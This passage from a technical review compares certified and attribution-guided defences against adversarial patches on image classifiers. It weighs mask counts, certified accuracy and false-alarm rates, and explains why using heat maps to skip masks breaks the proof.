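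MRCert uses up to four masks at once to issue certificates for such images. In a test on 500 ImageNet photographs with 16 × 16 pixel patches, it returned the right label with a certificate for 35.1% of the images on which the attack had succeeded, while PatchCURE did so for none.

Lyu and colleagues claim a much higher certified accuracy for recovery, 75.5% against 2% patches, with a single round of masks. They prove that at least k masks cover any patch, but not that the defence then returns the right label. The defence returns a label that appears exactly k times, or the majority label if there isn't one. With k = 6, the six masks that cover the patch would give "banana". If a seventh mask covered most of the patch and also gave "banana", that label would appear seven times, and the defence would return the majority label, which could be "toaster". Agreement under single masks does prove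 detection, so 75.5% may be more comparable with ViP's 74.6%. The single round doesn't save computation either, because the paper's formula gives 1,176 masks for these settings, more than PatchCleanser's 666 pairs.

### Exhaustive or attribution-guided masking?

The table compares two attribution-guided detectors with exhaustive masking on ImageNet. The networks differ, so small differences mean little.

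| Method | Network runs per image | Clean images flagged | Assumption about the patch | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Masking test | 50 gradient runs, up to 5 plain runs | 33% | Attribution finds it | None |
| Jujutsu | About 15 gradient runs, 2 plain runs, then a repair after an alarm | 1.74% | It works on most images and fits in the box | None |
| One round of 36 masks | 37 plain runs | 24.1% | One patch of at most 2% | An alarm, for 69.3% of images |
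| PatchCleanser, 36 masks | 36 to 666 plain runs | Raises no alarm | One patch of at most 2% | The right label, for 62.1% of images |

Attribution doesn't save computation here compared with one round of masks, because Integrated Gradients with 50 steps takes more model runs than 36 masks. Zhou and colleagues measured 0.16 seconds per image for HiCert with 36 masks, and as little as 0.02 seconds with fewer, larger masks.

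Exhaustive masking still raises far too many false alarms for most uses. If 1 image in 1,000 had a patch, its false alarm rate of 24.1% would mean that only about 0.4% of alarms were real, even if it detected every patch. Some of the false alarms are still useful as warnings of other errors, because in 45% of them the network had mislabelled the clean image.

The guarantee also depends on the patch's size and number. A patch can have any shape that fits inside the stated square, but a long, narrow one such as a pair of printed glasses needs a large square or a separate set of rectangular masks. Two patches can defeat masks made for one. To detect them, the defender has to test pairs of masks, which takes 666 runs for a set of 36 masks. Recovering the correct label requires testing combinations of four, and there are 82,251 of those, although a check can stop at the first wrong label. Zhou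 and colleagues report in *MRCert* that PatchCURE can't certify any 224 × 224 images against two patches of 48 × 48 pixels or larger.

In principle, attribution-guided defences such as concept-based masking don't require prior knowledge of the size or number of patches. But Mehrotra and colleagues tested their defence only on patches not optimised against the concepts, whereas PatchCleanser's certified accuracy holds for every patch within the size limit.

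### Can attribution reduce the number of masks?

A defender might use a heat map to choose the ten most suspicious of the 36 masks and skip the rest. This would break the proof, which requires testing the mask that covers the patch. An attacker could optimise the patch to avoid the heat map, so that the defender skips that mask.

Skipping a mask is safe only if its result is certain in advance. ScaleCert achieves this by removing the weaker neurons from the computation, so a mask over them can't change anything. A low Integrated Gradients score doesn't provide this certainty, because a pixel with a score of zero can still affect the output. PatchGuard can also choose a window to mask by the strength of the evidence in it, and its proof still holds. In its networks, the score for a label is a sum of local contributions, and a patch can change only the few contributions it reaches. An attacker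 who hides evidence from the defender therefore also removes it from the score.

With an ordinary network, attribution can still be used to order the masks. The detector can stop at the first disagreement, so starting with the region of highest attribution would often find a patch after one or two runs. An image would still pass only if the predictions under all 36 masks agreed, so the proof would still hold. But this would reduce computation only slightly, because most images are clean and about three quarters of those need every mask.

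Attribution could also help after an alarm, for example by showing a person where to look. But if a second test such as Jujutsu's transplant can cancel the alarm, the guarantee is lost, because an attacker can make a patch that sets off the first test and passes the second. To keep the guarantee, a defender can let attribution add alarms but not remove them, so attribution can't reduce the false alarms that are the main weakness of exhaustive masking.
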